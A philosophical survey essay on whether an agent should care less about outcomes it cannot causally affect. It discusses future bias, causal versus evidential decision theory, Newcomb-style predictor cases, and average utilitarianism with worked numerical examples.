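# Whether an agent should care less about outcomes it cannot causally affect

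## What the question asks

An agent's actions affect only some of what happens in the world. A person today cannot change what happened last year, or affect a galaxy too distant for a signal from Earth ever to reach. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should care less about such things because it cannot affect them, and about whether caring less would ever change its behaviour. Designers of artificial agents face the same question, because they have to specify which outcomes an agent should pursue and how much each one counts.

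Most people seem to care less about their own past pains, which they cannot affect, than about their future ones. Hare (2013), in *Time*, describes a patient who wakes with an aching jaw, unsure whether it is Thursday or Friday. The patient had an appointment to have some wisdom teeth removed, painfully but safely, on Thursday. If it is Thursday morning, the bad teeth are causing the ache and the operation is still to come. If it is Friday, the ache is from the operation. Hare expects that anyone in this position would want it to be Friday. He expects much the same preference even if the past operation would have been more painful than the future one. The patient might still be able to do something about future pain, but not about past pain. We need some vocabulary before asking whether this difference explains the preference and whether it would justify it.

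### What an action can reach

An outcome is *downstream* of an action if the action can causally influence it, whenever the outcome occurs. If the patient asks for a stronger anaesthetic, the coming pain is downstream of the request. An outcome is *upstream* of an action if it can influence the action but the action cannot influence it. Yesterday's extraction may lead the patient to ask for painkillers this morning, but the request cannot affect the extraction. An outcome is *unconnected* with an action if neither can influence the other, though the two may share a cause. Two sisters who grew up together but have since lost touch may both decide to leave their jobs on the same day. Neither decision influences the other, though their shared upbringing may have influenced both. An outcome is *unaffected* if it is either upstream or unconnected.

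An outcome is upstream or downstream only relative to a particular action. The pain of yesterday's tooth extraction is upstream of anything the patient does now, but downstream of the decision a month ago to book the appointment.

For most purposes, "upstream" means "past" and "downstream" means "future", but there are exceptions. Next year's solar eclipse is in the future, yet nobody can affect it. A flare that broke out on the Sun four minutes ago is in the past by the usual reckoning, but it cannot have affected what anyone on Earth is doing now, because light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth and no influence travels faster. For the same reason, nobody on Earth can now affect the flare. According to relativity, even the order in time of events like the flare and what people on Earth are doing now depends on the observer's motion, but all observers agree that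 neither can influence the other.

Conversely, in some stranger cases, an agent can causally affect an event with an earlier date. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) imagines a patient whose doctors offer her a choice between an hour of painful surgery tomorrow and a trip by time machine to the Middle Ages, where the same surgery would take two hours because medicine was worse. The medieval pain would be centuries in the past by the calendar, but her choice would cause it, and it would come later in her own experience. Podgorski thinks it would be irrational for her to take the trip, and suggests that people who care more about the future care about what is still to come in their own experience, whenever it happens in history.

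The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) discusses the idea that an effect may come earlier than its cause, which some physicists and philosophers have used to interpret results in quantum mechanics. The best-known objection is Max Black's "bilking argument" of 1956. Suppose a later event A causes an earlier event B. Once B has happened, someone could in principle prevent A, and then A cannot have been the cause. Defenders reply that this rules out backward causation only in the cases where someone does prevent A, and that in other cases A may still have caused B. They also distinguish influencing the past from changing it. On their view, a later event could be one of the causes of a painful Wednesday, but it could not turn that Wednesday into a painless one.

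A rule that gives less weight to whatever the agent cannot affect differs from one that gives less weight to the past, even if the two have the same implications in nearly all ordinary cases. For instance, only the first gives less weight to an operation tomorrow that the patient can neither cancel nor make less painful.

### Value, concern and choice

It is easy to confuse how good or bad an outcome is, how much an agent cares about it, and whether it counts in a choice. A stranger's toothache may be exactly as bad as one's own child's, but few people think it is a mistake to care more about the child's.

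Concern need not involve choice. Hare's patient is waiting for news and has nothing to decide, yet would be relieved to hear one answer and dismayed to hear the other. Regret is an even clearer case, since people mostly regret things they can no longer change. In *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, Kauppinen uses "regret" in a thin sense, to mean the preference that one had chosen otherwise. He counts any attitude of favouring one state over another as a preference, whether it shows in what a person is disposed to choose or only in hopes, wishes and regrets. Preferences that help to explain what an agent chooses are action-guiding. Kauppinen calls a preference between past and future pure if it never helps to explain the agent's choices.

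An agent that cares less about an outcome it cannot affect can still have reason to use that outcome as information. A patient who is indifferent to yesterday's pain may still need to know what the surgeon did yesterday to work out which tablets are safe today.

On one view, for something to be good is for it to be fitting to favour it, which makes value hard to separate from proper concern. If it is fitting to care less about a pain once it is over, the pain would seem to have become less bad. *Fitting Attitudes, Welfare, and Time* discusses an argument by Chris Heathwood against this analysis, in a dispute that partly concerns the bias towards the future. It is safer to leave the analysis open and keep value and concern separate. The *weight* of an outcome is then the number by which an agent multiplies the outcome's value when adding up what it cares about, so a person can give past pain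 a weight of zero without denying that it hurt.

### Expected utility and two ways of reading it

Decision theory turns concern into advice about choice. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each counted in proportion to its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

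Here A is the action and the sum is over S, the possible states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the formula with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose passing adds 10 to his utility, the effort of studying subtracts 2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 40 to 90 per cent. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 for not studying.

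The trouble is in the little word "if". An action can raise the probability of a state by helping to bring it about, or merely by being a sign of it. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells the agent to choose the action that, once taken as evidence, makes the expected state of the whole world best. It uses ordinary conditional probability, the probability of S given that the agent does A:

EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S given A) × U(A and S)

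*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells the agent to choose the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. In the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972, it uses the probability of a conditional statement about what would happen:

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × U(A and S)

The two formulas agree in the student's case but disagree in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, two people who think alike, know it, and have no contact. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each is 90 per cent sure that the other will choose as she does. The evidential formula gives cooperating a value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so EDT recommends cooperation. The causal formula uses a probability p that the twin cooperates, which is the same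 whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 3p + 1, so CDT recommends defection for every value of p. The agent's act does not affect the twin's, and the dispute is over whether the correlation between them should count. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor and two boxes of money, has the same structure.

This dispute is about the probabilities. How much the agent cares about an outcome is represented by the utility, the other factor in each product, and neither formula settles what the utility should cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three readings of an act's outcome, as a whole possible world, as everything that comes after the act, or as only what the act causes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper mentioned the last and narrowest reading as a possibility, and it gives the agent less to think about. But an outcome has to include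 everything the agent cares about, so an agent who cares about the past or about distant strangers cannot leave them out just to save effort.

CDT takes into account what the agent cannot affect, though the word "causal" can suggest otherwise. Brian Skyrms's version of the theory sorts facts into those the agent may influence and those the agent may not, and it keeps the probabilities of the second kind the same whichever act the agent chooses. The utilities in his formula depend on both kinds. Brian Hedden has objected on related grounds to the slogan that CDT favours options with good effects. He takes the guiding idea to be that CDT favours options that would have good outcomes if the agent took them, and an outcome can include much that the option did not cause.

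A weight is simplest to apply when value is *additive*, that is, when the value of a whole is the sum of separate contributions and the worth of one part does not depend on the others. The encyclopedia's example is an agent who wants only health, with a utility of 4, and wisdom, with a utility of 8. Having both is worth 12, and having neither is worth 0. If an action makes all four combinations equally likely, its expected utility is 6, and one reaches the same figure without listing combinations at all, by adding half of 4 to half of 8. With values like these an agent can sort the contributions by their causal relation to its action and write

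total concern = downstream value + w × unaffected value

where w is the weight. Plenty of things that people care about resist this treatment. Podgorski mentions those who want their lives to have an upward trajectory, with the good parts late. Such a person cannot say what a pleasant old age would be worth without knowing what came before it, so there is no separate contribution from the early years for w to multiply.

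### Future bias and temporal neutrality

Most philosophical writing about caring less for what one cannot affect concerns the past, and it usually describes this attitude in terms of when events happen. A person has a *future bias* if, other things equal, she prefers good experiences to be in her future and bad ones in her past. This bias differs from a preference for having good things soon, and the two can conflict. Parfit (1984) recalls deciding over his tenth birthday cake that he would eat the marzipan last from then on. This kept a pleasure ahead of him, whereas if he had been impatient he would have eaten it first.

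Future bias varies in strength. *Bias Towards the Future* distinguishes people who prefer pain to be past only when the experiences are equally painful from people who would accept more total pain if it were in the past. Let w be the weight the patient gives past pain, with future pain counted in full, and let the past operation be k times as painful as the future one. She should then hope for the past operation whenever k × w is less than 1. With a weight of 0.6, she would rather have had an operation one and a half times as painful than face the lesser one, but not one twice as painful. At a weight of zero the bias is absolute, and she would prefer any amount of past pain to the slightest future pain.

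*Temporal neutrality* is the view that the date of an experience makes no difference to how much one should care about it. Kauppinen adds that the timing of a good or a harm may still count where it contributes to the value of the life as a whole, so the view allows that a life may be better for improving over time. According to *Old Age and the Preference for the Future*, Parfit thought that a temporally neutral person could find looking back on pleasures as cheering as looking forward to them, and would have more and more to look back on with age.

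Neither definition mentions influence. The link between future bias and influence comes from the *practical irrelevance explanation*, the claim that people care less about the past because they cannot affect it. If that claim is false, future bias may have little to do with what people can affect, and a defence of future bias would not support discounting outcomes on the ground that an agent cannot affect them.

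### The possible answers

An agent might give outcomes it cannot causally affect the same weight as those it can, so that w is 1. It would then care as much about a unit of past suffering, or of suffering in places no signal can reach, as about a unit of suffering it could prevent. It might instead set w somewhere between 0 and 1, which requires choosing a value. Or it might set w to 0 and care only about outcomes it can affect. An agent could also give different weights to different unaffected outcomes. For example, a person could be indifferent to the past and still care fully about people living now beyond the reach of any signal.

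The last possibility is to give weight only to effects that come about through certain causal routes. Suppose a hospital's managers want to reward it for the health of its patients. The hospital can raise their average health by treating people well or by turning away the sickest, and it causes the improvement either way. The managers could credit it only for improvements that come from treatment, not from the selection of patients. An objective of this kind is *path-specific*. Under such an objective, an agent may get no credit for an outcome even if it can easily affect that outcome.

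## When the weight on unaffected outcomes changes a choice

An agent's choice is often the same whether it sets w to 1, to 0 or to something in between. If the agent follows CDT and its values are additive, the weight cancels out when it compares its options. The short proof of this also shows where to look for exceptions.

### Why the weight usually cancels

Skyrms's version of CDT is the easiest to work with here. Let K be a full description of the factors outside the agent's influence, and C a description of the factors it may influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula as

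CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C given K and A) × U(C and K and A)

The inner sum, over C, is how well the action would do on average if K were true. The outer sum averages these results over the possible Ks, weighting each K by how probable the agent thinks it is.

If value is additive, the utility splits into the value of what is downstream, D(C), and the weighted value of what is unaffected, w × B(K). Putting this into the formula gives

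EU(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C given K and A) × D(C) + w × Σ P(K) × B(K)

The action A does not appear in the last term, so that term has the same value for every action. When the agent subtracts the expected utility of one action from that of another, the term and its weight cancel.

Suppose Hare's patient learns that the operation is over, but she cannot remember whether it caused one hour of pain or three, and thinks these equally likely. She can now choose a dressing that will leave her sore for two hours or one that will leave her sore for five. If each hour of pain counts as −1 and w is 1, the two-hour dressing scores −2 − 2 = −4 and the five-hour dressing scores −2 − 5 = −7, where the first −2 in each sum is her expected past pain. If w is 0, the scores are −2 and −5. The two-hour dressing scores three points higher in both cases.

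The past can still matter as information, because K also appears in the other term. Only its goodness or badness is idle.

The agent must also sort outcomes once for the whole decision, not separately for each option. An example from Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, used there for another purpose, shows why. An agent and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of them presses. The agent is certain Mary will press hers this evening. The first press disconnects both buttons, so if the agent presses earlier, her press will cause the improvement, and otherwise Mary's will. Kment thinks pressing is no better than not pressing, since the agent does not care who causes the improvement.

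Suppose the improvement is worth 100 and the agent gives a weight of 0.5 to whatever she does not cause. Pressing is then worth 100 and leaving it to Mary is worth 50, so the agent would give up almost 50 to cause an improvement that will happen whatever she does. To avoid this, she has to treat the improvement as unaffected under both options.

EDT uses the probability of K given the action, where CDT uses the plain probability of K:

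EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(K given A) × Σ P(C given K and A) × D(C) + w × Σ P(K given A) × B(K)

The last term now contains A. It is w times the value the agent would expect the unaffected part of the world to have if she learned that she had done A. If that expected value is higher for one action than for another, w times the difference counts in favour of the first action. If her actions are no evidence about K, then P(K given A) equals P(K), and the term cancels as before.

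Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, describes a choice between options that differ only in this kind of news. Yesterday someone predicted which of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, the agent would take. Both boxes now contain $100 if the prediction was Lefty, and $10 if it was Righty. The agent is certain that the prediction was right. Lefty is therefore worth $100 under EDT and Righty $10, while under CDT they are worth the same, because she would get the same amount from either. As Gallow points out, a follower of EDT would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A friend who could see into both boxes would think this a waste of money, whatever he saw. Gallow thinks the appeal of Lefty comes from confusing control over one's evidence with control over the world.

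### The Predictors

In ordinary life, what a person does now is rarely much evidence of how much pain she has already had. In *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, Tarsney (2017) devised a case in which an agent must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser one in the future. The survey paper *Future bias in action* adapts the case with the following numbers.

Aliens called the Predictors abduct a person and give her painful electric shocks for several days, until she has lost count. Before they release her, they offer her one more shock. They predicted her answer before the first shock. If they predicted that she would accept, they gave her 10,000 shocks, and if they predicted that she would refuse, they gave her 10,100. They will repair any physical damage and prevent lasting psychological harm, so only the pain itself matters.

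Let p be the accuracy of the prediction, the same for acceptances and refusals, and let w be the weight the person gives to shocks she has already had. The weighted number of shocks she should expect under EDT is

accept: w × (10,000p + 10,100(1 − p)) + 1

refuse: w × (10,100p + 10,000(1 − p))

Refusing is therefore worse than accepting by 100w(2p − 1) − 1, so EDT recommends the extra shock when 100w(2p − 1) is greater than 1. If the Predictors are right 99 per cent of the time, w must be above 1/98, or about 0.0102, for EDT to recommend it. A temporally neutral person, with w at 1, would expect 10,002 shocks in all if she accepts and 10,099 if she refuses. A person who is indifferent to past pain refuses, because accepting only adds a shock.

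The threshold is so low because a hundred past shocks are at stake for each future one. Someone who thinks a past shock matters only a fiftieth as much as a future one should still accept. Even mediocre predictions can be enough, since a temporally neutral person should accept if p is above 50.5 per cent, and someone with a weight of 0.02 should accept if it is above 75 per cent. If the Predictors had instead given only one extra shock to those they expected to refuse, no weight up to 1 would make accepting worthwhile when the predictions are fallible.

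According to CDT, however, the person should refuse at every value of w, even if she cares as much about the past as about the future. The number of past shocks does not depend causally on what she does now, so she should use the same expected number, N, for both options. The expected disvalue is then wN + 1 if she accepts and wN if she refuses.

Tarsney's own case is of this kind. *Bias Towards the Future*, which he co-wrote, describes it as a Newcomb-like case in which the choice is evidence about past pain. Tarsney thinks it shows that future bias can affect which actions are rational as well as which attitudes are. He uses this to argue against justifying the bias by the direction of causation.

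It may seem perverse to accept a painful shock in order to have had fewer. The dialogue *Newcomb University* treats a similar idea comically. Professor Evidentia's laboratory always acts to minimise the expected number of shocks people receive, and she greets a visitor by preparing to shock her for the visitor's own sake. A follower of EDT could reply that people who accept the Predictors' offer leave with fewer shocks on average. A follower of CDT would agree, but add that each of them could have left with one fewer still.

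### When the choice does affect the past

In the survey's version of Tarsney's case, unlike the original, the Predictors can travel in time. After watching the person choose, one of them goes back a week and reports the choice, so that the others can give the right number of shocks. The choice therefore affects the shocks, even though they come before it.

If the report is certain to get through, both rules give the same answer. Refusing causes a hundred extra past shocks and accepting causes one future shock, so the person should accept if 100w is greater than 1, where w is the weight she gives to the past. She should therefore refuse if w is below 0.01, as it is for someone indifferent to the past. A weight on outcomes she cannot affect would not apply to these shocks, because she can affect them, so she should accept however low that weight was.

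*Bias Towards the Future* reports a footnote in which Tarsney points out that future bias can matter to a follower of CDT as long as she thinks backward causation may be possible. Suppose she gives the time-travel story a probability of r and otherwise takes the number of past shocks to be fixed. Accepting then prevents 100r past shocks on average, and she should accept when 100rw is greater than 1. This means she needs to think the story more than 1 per cent likely if w is 1, and more than 10 per cent likely if w is 0.1.

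Information from the future does not always let an agent influence the past. In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has left one gift for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. The agent has a decorative sticker, which makes no difference to who opens which gift. An oracle who knows the future tells her that the gift she will put the sticker on contains the toy. Putting it on her own gift would be excellent evidence that she is getting the toy. But the sticker has no influence on what Santa packed, because nobody tells him what the oracle said. Gallow concludes that CDT gives her no reason to put the sticker on one gift rather than the other. In the survey's version of the Predictors case, by contrast, the message reaches the aliens while they can still act on it.

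Nikk Effingham and Huw Price each argue that information from the future sometimes makes it rational to choose as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in Newcomb problems. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* rejects both arguments.

### Why weights cannot turn EDT into CDT

At a weight of zero, EDT agrees with CDT about the original Predictors case. But Newcomb's problem shows that a follower of CDT is not just a follower of EDT who does not care about the past.

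In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, Kment calculates the values under EDT as

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

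both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under CDT, the probability q that the million is there is the same whether she takes one box or both. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she should take both.

The agent cares about the money, which arrives after she chooses, and not about the past prediction for its own sake. Setting the weight on the past to zero therefore leaves the expected payoffs at 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, so a follower of EDT still takes one box.

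An agent could give zero weight to everything she cannot affect, not only to the past. In Kment's version, she gets the opaque box as a gift whatever she does, so its contents might count as unaffected. If they have no weight, taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000, so EDT recommends taking both. But this agent does not care whether she wins a million dollars, and followers of CDT usually do.

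EDT and CDT can also disagree when nothing in the unaffected part has value. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $10 if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, wrote down yesterday that the agent would buy it. If she doesn't buy it, she neither gains nor loses anything. If she buys it, she should be 99 per cent sure of winning, so under EDT the ticket is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = $8.90, and she should buy it. Now suppose she starts out thinking it only 5 per cent likely that she will buy. The probability that the predictor wrote down "buy" is then 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.9 per cent, so under CDT the ticket is worth 0.059 × 10 − 1 = −$0.41, and she should not buy it. She cares what the predictor wrote only because it affects her winnings, so there is nothing for w to multiply.

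EDT and CDT differ in the probabilities they use, so a change in those probabilities can lead them to the same choice. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both. A naive follower of EDT gives up smoking because smokers get cancer more often. But once she takes the gene into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer, since among people with the gene, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. Ellery Eells suggested that she might not need a genetic test, because a craving for a cigarette could already give her the evidence she needs.

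Something similar could happen with the Predictors. Suppose they based their prediction on the same traits that now incline the person to accept. Once she notices the inclination, she may learn little more about the past by accepting. Let g be the difference between her probability of having had 10,000 shocks if she accepts and if she refuses. EDT recommends accepting when 100wg exceeds 1. If g falls below 0.01, it recommends refusing even when w is 1. Vassend thinks that this way of imitating CDT has limits, and that EDT cannot handle some ordinary cases in which the best act will not influence the desired outcome.

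### Bets on the past

CDT's treatment of unaffected facts can also look mistaken. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has devised bets on the past that seem to show this. In Kment's version, an agent is certain that determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything she does. She must choose whether to raise her arm, and her winnings depend on P, the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws, guarantees that she does not raise it.

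| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Do not raise arm | +$1 | −$10 |

Her choice does not affect yesterday or the laws, so under CDT she should use the same probability q for P in both rows. Raising her arm is worth 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1, and not raising it is worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10. CDT therefore recommends raising it, since that is worth $9 more. But she is certain that P is false if she raises her arm, so she will lose $1, and that P is true if she does not, so she will win $1. EDT therefore recommends not raising it, and Ahmed and Kment both think this is clearly right.

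As in Newcomb's problem, the weight the agent puts on the past doesn't affect her choice, because she wants to win money and doesn't care what the universe was like at noon yesterday. The question is whether she should keep the probability of P the same when she considers different actions.

Kment traces the mistake to how CDT handles what would happen if she acted differently. On David Lewis's influential account, if she had raised her arm, which she did not do, the past would have been the same until just before, and a small violation of the actual laws would have let her arm go up. She can therefore imagine raising her arm while P is true and collecting $10, though she is certain that this combination is impossible.

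Kment proposes that she hold fixed every fact she is certain her decision does not affect, including facts about which past states lead to which actions. She should then evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all these facts. This proposal combines EDT and CDT. She evaluates an option A by EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, and by CDT on the assumption that they do not. The value of A is the average of the two results, weighted by her probabilities for these assumptions given that A is compatible with the unaffected facts.

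The mixture's recommendations sometimes differ from Ahmed's. Suppose an agent thinks that L, a deterministic theory, is probably a law of nature. She has to assert or deny L, and wants only to say something true. She gives 60 per cent probability to L being true and guaranteeing that she denies it, 10 per cent to L being true and guaranteeing that she asserts it, and 30 per cent to L being false and her choice being open. To evaluate asserting L, Kment sets aside the 60 per cent, because it is incompatible with her asserting L. L is true in 10 of the remaining 40, so asserting it has a one in four chance of being right. To evaluate denying L, he sets aside the 10 per cent. L is false in 30 of the remaining 90, so denying it has a one in three chance of being right. His method therefore recommends that she deny L even though she is 70 per cent sure it is true, which he finds plausible on reflection.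 EDT recommends asserting L, because in this example neither answer is evidence for or against it.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule recommends one box if the agent is certain that unaffected facts determine her choice, and both boxes if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, the recommendation depends on the details of her beliefs. Accepting the rule means giving up the general form of the principle that she should take both boxes because she gets $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Many followers of CDT refuse to give this up. Howard Sobel, for example, maintained that taking both boxes is better even if the predictor is certain to be right.

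Under Kment's rule, someone who faces the original Predictors and is certain that unaffected facts determine her choice should reason as EDT requires. If the prediction is 99 per cent accurate, she should accept the extra shock when w is above 0.0102, even though her choice has no effect on the past shocks. So the weight makes no difference to her choice only on the orthodox understanding of CDT, on which the probabilities of unaffected facts stay the same whatever she does.

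### Average welfare and the Egyptology objection

A follower of orthodox CDT can still find that the past matters to her choice if her values are not additive. *Average utilitarianism* is the view that one population is better than another if the average welfare of its members, over their whole lives, is higher. It is usual to include everyone who ever lives. Suppose n people have an average welfare of m, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of x without making anyone else better or worse off. The average would change by

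(nm + x)/(n + 1) − m = (x − m)/(n + 1)

Having the child is therefore an improvement if x is greater than m, and m depends partly on people who are long dead.

Suppose 10 people are alive with a welfare of 60 each, 90 people died earlier, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of 65. If the dead had a welfare of 40 each, the average across all 100 people is 42 and the child would raise it. If the dead had a welfare of 70 each, the average is 69 and the child would lower it. The couple's choice has the same effects in both cases. The example involves no prediction or correlation, and a couple who follow CDT and know the facts should have the child in the first case but not the second.

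The weight on the past now makes a difference as well. An average is not a sum of separate contributions, so there is more than one way to apply a weight to it. Perhaps the most natural is to treat each dead person as w of a person, both in adding up the welfare and in counting the people. If the dead had a welfare of 70, the average is then

(600 + 6,300w)/(10 + 90w)

The weighted average is 69 when w is 1 and 60 when w is 0. It equals the child's welfare, 65, when w is 1/9, so the couple should have the child if w is below 1/9 and should not if it is above. If they applied the weight only to the welfare of the dead and still counted each dead person fully, a weight of zero would lower the average to 6, and almost any child with a life worth living would raise it.

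In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit objected that average utilitarianism makes the choice to have a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. If they had very good lives, the average is higher, and a new child is more likely to lower it. He thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on whether to have children. The objection also applies to other views on which the value of a life depends on how well unrelated people fare, including some that value equality. Total utilitarianism avoids it by adding up everyone's welfare, so a child with a welfare of 65 adds 65 to the total however well the Egyptians lived.

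An average utilitarian could leave out the dead, which amounts to setting w to zero. This removes the Egyptians from the average but not people in distant galaxies, whose welfare would be just as irrelevant to the couple's choice. Oddly, it also means that the child in the example would have lowered the average while the 90 people with a welfare of 70 were alive but would raise it after they died, even though nobody's life has turned out better or worse than expected.

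Another reply is to accept that the past matters. Most people already think it can, because a promise made last year may settle what someone ought to do today. But a promise matters because it is owed to somebody. The Egyptians have no claim on the couple, and nothing the couple do will make the Egyptians' lives better or worse, so the comparison does little to make Parfit's result easier to accept.

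Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), show that additive and non-additive views differ less in practice when the population the agent cannot affect is very large. If that population has n people with average welfare m, adding k people with welfare x changes the average by k(x − m)/(n + k). When n is enormous compared with k, this is very nearly k(x − m)/n, so each extra person contributes almost the same amount. Average utilitarianism then ranks the agent's options almost as *critical-level utilitarianism* does. This is an additive view on which a new life makes things better only if its welfare is above a fixed level, here m. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real unaffected population may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

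The critical level still depends on how well the Egyptians lived, so their result does not answer Parfit. But it does mean the couple would need only one number from the historians, and that number may not change much with the weight. In the example, halving w from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average only from 69 to about 68.2, because the dead still greatly outnumber the living. With a larger past population, w would have to be closer to zero to change the couple's answer.

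## Whether lack of influence justifies caring less

Under orthodox CDT and with additive values, an agent makes the same choices however much it cares about what it cannot affect. Some philosophers think it is therefore permissible for the agent to care less about such things because, on their view, concern exists to guide action. It moves people to avoid pain and seek pleasure, which they can no longer do once the pain or pleasure is over.

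This argument has a gap. Someone who cares fully about past pain makes the same choices as someone who cares less, so she acts no worse. At most, practical considerations leave her free to give past pain any weight. To justify a low weight, we need a further reason, for instance that distress about the past is unpleasant or takes attention away from things she can still change.

Philosophers often trace the argument to David Hume. In *Of contiguity and distance in space and time*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that a future event affects people more than an equally distant past one. He thought this was easy to explain for the will. Nobody can alter the past, so "'tis not strange it shou'd never determine the will". But he treated the effect on the passions, such as hope and grief, as a separate, open question.

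Hume answered that question by appealing to the imagination. Our thoughts move most easily in the order events happened, as historians' narratives do. Thinking about last week goes against this order, and the effort makes the past event seem fainter. We also picture the future as always approaching and the past as always retreating. Miller (2021), in *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias*, points out that those who quote the remark about the will often miss this and credit Hume with the practical irrelevance explanation of people's feelings. Hume was only explaining these feelings, and his explanation doesn't justify them, because a faint idea of a pain is no evidence that the pain was mild.

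### Pain that nobody can prevent

The best-known example of future bias comes from Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*. He imagines being in hospital for an operation that is completely safe but very painful, because he has to co-operate with the surgeon and so cannot have an anaesthetic. Afterwards the hospital gives patients a drug that removes their memories of the last few hours. He wakes up and cannot tell whether he has had the operation. The nurse knows he is one of two patients, but not which. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will have a one-hour operation later today. While the nurse goes to find out, Parfit hopes he is the one who suffered for ten hours.

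The drug makes the comparison fair because, without memory of the past pain, the patient can only believe that it happened and imagine what it was like, just as people can only believe that future pain is coming and imagine what it will be like. For readers who distrust the amnesia, Parfit adds a version without it. The patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and the treatment is over, or he suffered for two hours and has another hour to come. He would still prefer the first, even though it means five hours of pain in total instead of three.

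These preferences limit the weight w that the patient gives to past pain. To prefer ten past hours to one future hour, he must give past pain a weight below 1/10. In the second version, 5w must be less than 2w + 1, so w must be below 1/3. Parfit's own weight seems to be zero. He believes he would be completely indifferent if someone reminded him of a forgotten month of agony from ten years ago.

Parfit argues that the patient cannot justify his preference by saying that he cannot affect the past. He gives the case of prisoners who know they will be tortured later that day and can do nothing about it. They dread the torture even though it is inevitable, and they are greatly relieved when it is over, although they had no more influence over it before than they do afterwards.

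The objection also applies to the patient in the hospital. Suppose he can neither refuse nor postpone the operation. Then he can affect neither possible operation, so a weight w based on influence applies equally to both. The ten hours count as 10w and the one hour as w, so he should hope for the one hour if w is positive and be indifferent if w is zero. The weight was supposed to justify preferring the ten-hour operation, but it cannot do so in either case.

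Hare makes the same objection and adds that he cannot see why lacking control over a pain should make it more welcome. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, lists Dale Dorsey among the philosophers who have raised this objection, and takes it as a reason to look for a different justification. In a passage that Miller quotes, Dorsey also imagines that people could change the past with a time machine or a "hotline to God". He thinks few of them would accept a less painful operation today to undo a ten-hour one yesterday. If he is right, people would still care less about the past if they could influence it, just as they still dread a future they cannot influence.

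Miller gives an example in which discounting an event's value for lack of influence produces the wrong ranking. God tells someone that an event will happen to her whatever anyone does, and that it will be either very pleasant, worth 200, or very painful, worth −200. She can also bring about another event worth 199. Miller thinks that if the inevitable event is the pleasant one, she should prefer it to the other. But if she discounted its value by more than 0.5% because it was going to happen anyway, she would rank it lower.

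One could reply that the prisoners' dread is a mistake. The Stoics taught that people should not be distressed by what is not up to them, and a consistent Stoic would give tomorrow's inevitable torture as little weight as yesterday's. The objection starts from how people feel, so it does not refute this view. But the Stoic cannot use the view to defend ordinary future bias, because if inevitable pain doesn't matter while it is still to come, there is no reason to be relieved when it is over.

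### A useful rule of thumb

Defenders of future bias can accept that some future pains are inevitable and say that an attitude only needs to suit most cases. People can prevent or reduce many future pains but no past ones. Minding past pains just as much would distract them from pains they could still avoid. On this view, future bias is a rule of thumb that works well because causes normally come before their effects.

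Natural selection could explain how people came to follow such a rule. James Maclaurin and Heather Dyke proposed such an explanation in 2002. Suhler and Callender's *Thank Goodness that Argument is Over* (2012) developed another, which draws on empirical psychology as well as evolutionary theory. In Hare's simple version, ancestral creatures that focused on the future did better than those that focused on the past, and an efficient way to focus on the future is to care a great deal about future pains and not at all about past ones.

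The prisoners' dread fits this account too. An animal that stopped minding a danger as soon as it judged the danger inevitable would give up too early whenever it was wrong. Minding all future pains would be safer, even though some of the dread would be useless.

Explaining why people have a bias does not by itself give a reason to approve of it. Hare notes that even if the bias is useful, that is a reason to want the preference, not a reason to think that past pain is preferable. Someone offered $100 to admire a bad painting would have a reason to want to admire it, but the painting would be no better. Hare also doubts that he needs the bias, since he thinks he can attend to what he can control without it. He thinks he may even be better off without it in old age, when he has little future left.

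Parfit objects that the same defence would justify caring more about the near future than the distant future. People have less time to prevent a pain an hour away than one a year away, so they need to attend to it more urgently. But most philosophers think it irrational to choose a much worse pain merely because it comes later.

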